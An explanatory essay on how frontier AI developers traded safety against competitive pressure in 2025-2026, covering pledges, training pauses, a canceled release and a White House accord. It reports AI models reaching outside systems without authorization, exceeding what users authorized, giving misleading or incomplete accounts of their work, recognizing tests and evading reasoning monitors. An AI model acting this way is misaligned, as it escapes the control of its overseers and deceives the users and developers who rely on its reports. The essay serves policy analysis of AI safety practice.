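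Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, when a new version of its safety policy took effect that dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing down and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting a model's release, eight had conditions for halting its development, and Anthropic's policy at the time had both.

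The leader in Armstrong's race model also chooses more safety when its lead is larger. But a pledge that applies only to a clear leader may never apply to anyone. If three developers are within weeks of each other, each can say it has no lead to give up.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic unilaterally held back a working version of its Claude model, partly to avoid starting a race among AI developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway.

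The law may also discourage strict promises. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that isn't sure it can keep a strict promise therefore has a reason to make a vaguer one, although there is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic.

### OpenAI's pauses in August

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached outside systems without authorization, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI separately announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

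OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI therefore slowed work on Astra until the safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not wait for proof of the danger, whereas NASA's engineers, before the *Columbia* accident, in effect had to prove that the foam strike was dangerous before managers would investigate it.

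On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for tighter controls. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always promised to act if "capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

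OpenAI gave up research time and computing capacity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to frontier research but gives no total. Much of the work on Astra waited until engineers moved it to more secure systems, and they prioritized safety research in the move.

OpenAI also gave its staff more of what Schulman called control slack, the freedom to act without waiting for orders. If monitoring raises an alarm about a serious breach, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This resembles the rule on aircraft carriers that any sailor who sees a danger must stop flight operations.

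The framework leaves more important decisions to senior managers. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If those leaders also have to deliver new models, they may find it harder to call for a delay than a separate team would.

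Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* calls the slowdown one of the first times a developer publicly held back development because of security concerns. Some rivals kept releasing models. According to 9to5Mac, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. In Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, Altman said the company needed a little longer, "but hopefully not too long". OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

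### A second pause and a canceled release

On September 20, an OpenAI model in training again reached an outside system without authorization. The company paused training and internal use of its most capable models wherever they could use software tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI restricted internet access, used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defenses, and fixed the ones they found.

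OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, rivals may have thought it was still holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

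During the second pause, OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Jain said the model gave up less easily on hard tasks, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorized and didn't clearly communicate what work it had done. Its persistence may be related to the first fault, since a model that tries harder to finish a task may also be more likely to exceed its instructions.

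The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The timing shows that OpenAI gave a rival an advantage, but not that Anthropic was responding to the cancellation, since Anthropic must have prepared its launch earlier.

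OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so the cancellation was partly a delay. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Customers who had expected a better model in October therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the pauses and the canceled release evidently had not driven investors away.

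It is unclear how far OpenAI had fixed GPT-6.1's faults in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's safety report on the new model in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on his blog thezvi. OpenAI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles the second fault OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with the older GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still be better than the canceled GPT-6.1.

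The tests may also have become less reliable. The new model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore suggest OpenAI is losing ground. The canceled release shows that in September a failed test could stop a product, but blocking releases that fail tests protects less if models learn to behave differently during tests.

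### What Anthropic stopped

Four of Anthropic's models reached outside systems without authorization during tests, according to The Indian Express (2026). The company then suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training. It said in August that it had paused the training for several weeks, and it moved about 150 engineers, nearly 3 percent of its staff, to security, reliability and privacy work. Some of this work also helps sales, since reliable service keeps customers from leaving.

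Anthropic may have lost more time to a different precaution. It delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month while it improved protection against theft. If compute triples every year, a month's delay sets a developer back as much as permanently giving up almost 9 percent of its compute. That is more than the 6 percent of research compute Anthropic used for safety in the week for which it published figures. But the comparison overstates the setback, because the delay affected one model while other research could continue.

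Anthropic's rivals did not pause when it did. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others. He blames this mainly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of Astra, and doesn't attribute it to the pauses.

In its prospectus, Anthropic also disclosed a case where precaution directly reduces revenue. The Indian Express reports that between 5 and 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps charging these customers while it investigates them. It expects the proportion to fall as enforcement improves, but says this could reduce its growth. Some of the violations were breaches of commercial terms rather than dangerous uses, so the figure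 is an upper limit on what stricter safety enforcement could have cost.

### Three ways to explain the record

The simplest explanation is that pressure leads developers to reduce precautions gradually while nothing goes wrong, much as Rasmussen described. After an incident they stop briefly, repair the fault it exposed, and resume. The shorter tests of 2025, the weaker pledge of February 2026 and the pauses after the summer's incidents all fit this pattern. The August slowdown of Astra fits less well, because it followed an internal evaluation and Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 because of test results, though managers who had just dealt with several incidents may have taken those results more seriously than they would have a year earlier.

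A second explanation is that firms can stop when they have enough money or a large enough lead. If so, the richest developers and those furthest ahead should stop most readily. Anthropic's revised pledge explicitly makes a pause depend on having a lead. But OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round less than two weeks before the report of shorter tests, so money alone evidently didn't protect testing time. And when OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1, Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considered clearly the best model available, so OpenAI seems to have held back a product while it was behind.

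The pauses also took more time than cash. OpenAI, which relies heavily on new investment, paused at least as visibly as Anthropic, which has a large cash reserve. This is consistent with the race models, in which cash does little for a developer that fears coming second.

The last explanation is that reputation and liability already make safety profitable. If so, a developer should act when customers, courts or regulators are likely to notice a fault, even before an incident, but may neglect catastrophic risks that outsiders can't judge. The canceled release fits this well. A business customer would soon notice an agent that exceeded its instructions or gave a misleading account of its work. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general sought to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on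 rogue AI agents. Anthropic's protection against theft also had a commercial benefit, because a thief could sell or copy its most valuable product.

| Episode | Pressure wins until an incident | Rich or leading firms can stop | Safety already pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Fits | Poor fit, since OpenAI had ample funding | Poor fit |
| Anthropic's weaker pledge, February 2026 | Fits | Fits, if it had no clear lead | Poor fit |
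| OpenAI's August pauses | Partly, since a test of Astra also prompted them | Fits, if Astra was ahead | Partly |
| OpenAI's September pause | Fits | Unclear | Partly |
| Canceled GPT-6.1 release | Partly, since tests prompted it | Poor fit, since Anthropic had the better model | Fits |
| Anthropic's delayed training | Unclear | Fits, since it had ample cash | Fits |

Six episodes at two companies can't establish which explanation is best, especially since more than one may be true. The public record is also skewed toward pauses, because companies have good reason to announce them, while outsiders usually learn about a shortened test only if someone leaks it. A pause during a quiet year by a developer that was behind would be much stronger evidence against the first two explanations than anything that happened in 2026. Shorter tests after a long period without incidents would support the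 first explanation.

### When cost does not decide

These explanations mostly treat a developer as weighing a precaution's drawbacks against its benefits. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this is often the wrong way to predict what developers will do.

The essay begins with a case in which slack helps safety. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but is under outside pressure, for example from a less careful competitor a year behind. It adopts whichever measures reduce risk most for a given loss of usefulness. It becomes safer if researchers invent safeguards that sacrifice less usefulness, or if it becomes willing to give up more. It should also devote more resources to safety as it becomes more capable, provided that each further gain in speed is worth less to it than the one before. Redwood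 Research adds that the benefit of slack is smaller than it appears, because advances spread to rivals through products, conversations, new hires and hacking.

The same reasoning can apply when a developer doesn't share the advocate's concerns but has to negotiate with people who do. Suppose valuable employees threaten to leave, and managers agree to changes that slow the company by up to 5 percent. The employees will choose the changes they think reduce risk most within that limit. They are well placed to do this because they work there and can check whether managers keep the agreement.

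It fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then has a reason to satisfy them whether or not its measures reduce the risk. Suppose one measure slows a developer by 1 percent and lowers the chance of a disaster by 3 percentage points, while another slows it by 4 percent and lowers the chance by only 1 point, but is much easier to explain to the public. A developer that wanted to reduce risk with the least delay would adopt the first. One that wanted to quiet its critics might adopt the second and stop there. With more slack, it might spend the extra money on further measures that look good.

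A Redwood Research essay recommends judging some safety proposals by how feasible it is to get a company to adopt them. Feasibility depends on cost, but also on whether outsiders can understand a measure and check that the company has carried it out. The essay favors techniques that still work when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed. Outsiders can test whether monitoring catches a misbehaving model more easily than they can judge whether the model's goals are good.

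Redwood Research doubts that a legal cap on risk would restore the simple trade-off by letting each developer meet the cap in the cheapest way. It expects companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover each year, which regulators would never knowingly accept. If a company reported that its risk was below a legal limit, Redwood would suspect the assessment before concluding that the limit was too high. This argument depends on a very high estimate of the danger, so it is weaker for anyone who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent.

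The account fits parts of the 2026 record. A pause is easy for the public to understand, so a company under scrutiny might choose one even if better monitoring would reduce risk more. OpenAI paused training and expanded its monitoring, which is consistent with both a sincere attempt to reduce risk and a response to its critics.

### Acting alone or together

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said no company could risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

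Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, so the petition was not simply a protest by staff against their managers. Redwood Research considers it most efficient for employees to bargain with their own company over particular precautions, but the petition did not use this method.

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that each company host outside evaluators, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as accepting evaluators but refusing to slow down unless the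 whole industry does.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. On September 15 he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can stop when it finds a problem. That may be enough for faults a company can find and fix in its own model, but it depends on every company being willing to look for them, and it doesn't address dangers that come from the speed of the whole industry.

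OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can each stop some work for weeks on their own, but they claim they can't slow down alone for long. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, whereas the common rule in Gan's model would lengthen a dangerous period of development by 51 months. A developer acting alone could easily survive a 25-day delay but be ruined by a 51-month one. However, nobody has tested the claim by trying a longer pause. A company that wants to keep racing could also make the same claim, and supporting a common rule requires little sacrifice until the rule exists.

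Axios reports that American developers and policymakers also fear that a slowdown in the United States alone would let Chinese developers take the lead. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by developers, together with government measures to change developers' incentives, help with monitoring and encourage international cooperation. It promised that detailed proposals for pacing would follow.

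### What the White House accord binds

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no penalties, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

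A company that broke its promise might still face consequences under other laws. Regulators or shareholders could accuse it of deception if it falsely told customers or investors that it had passed an audit. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection, data privacy and the safety of its products. Legal action of this kind would punish a company for making false statements about safety, but not for truthfully admitting that it had decided to move faster.

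The accord doesn't limit how fast any company trains or releases models, and it doesn't cover Chinese developers. Its audits could reduce risk if they led companies to improve their safeguards, but a signatory could pass every audit and still bring forward its next release to beat a rival.
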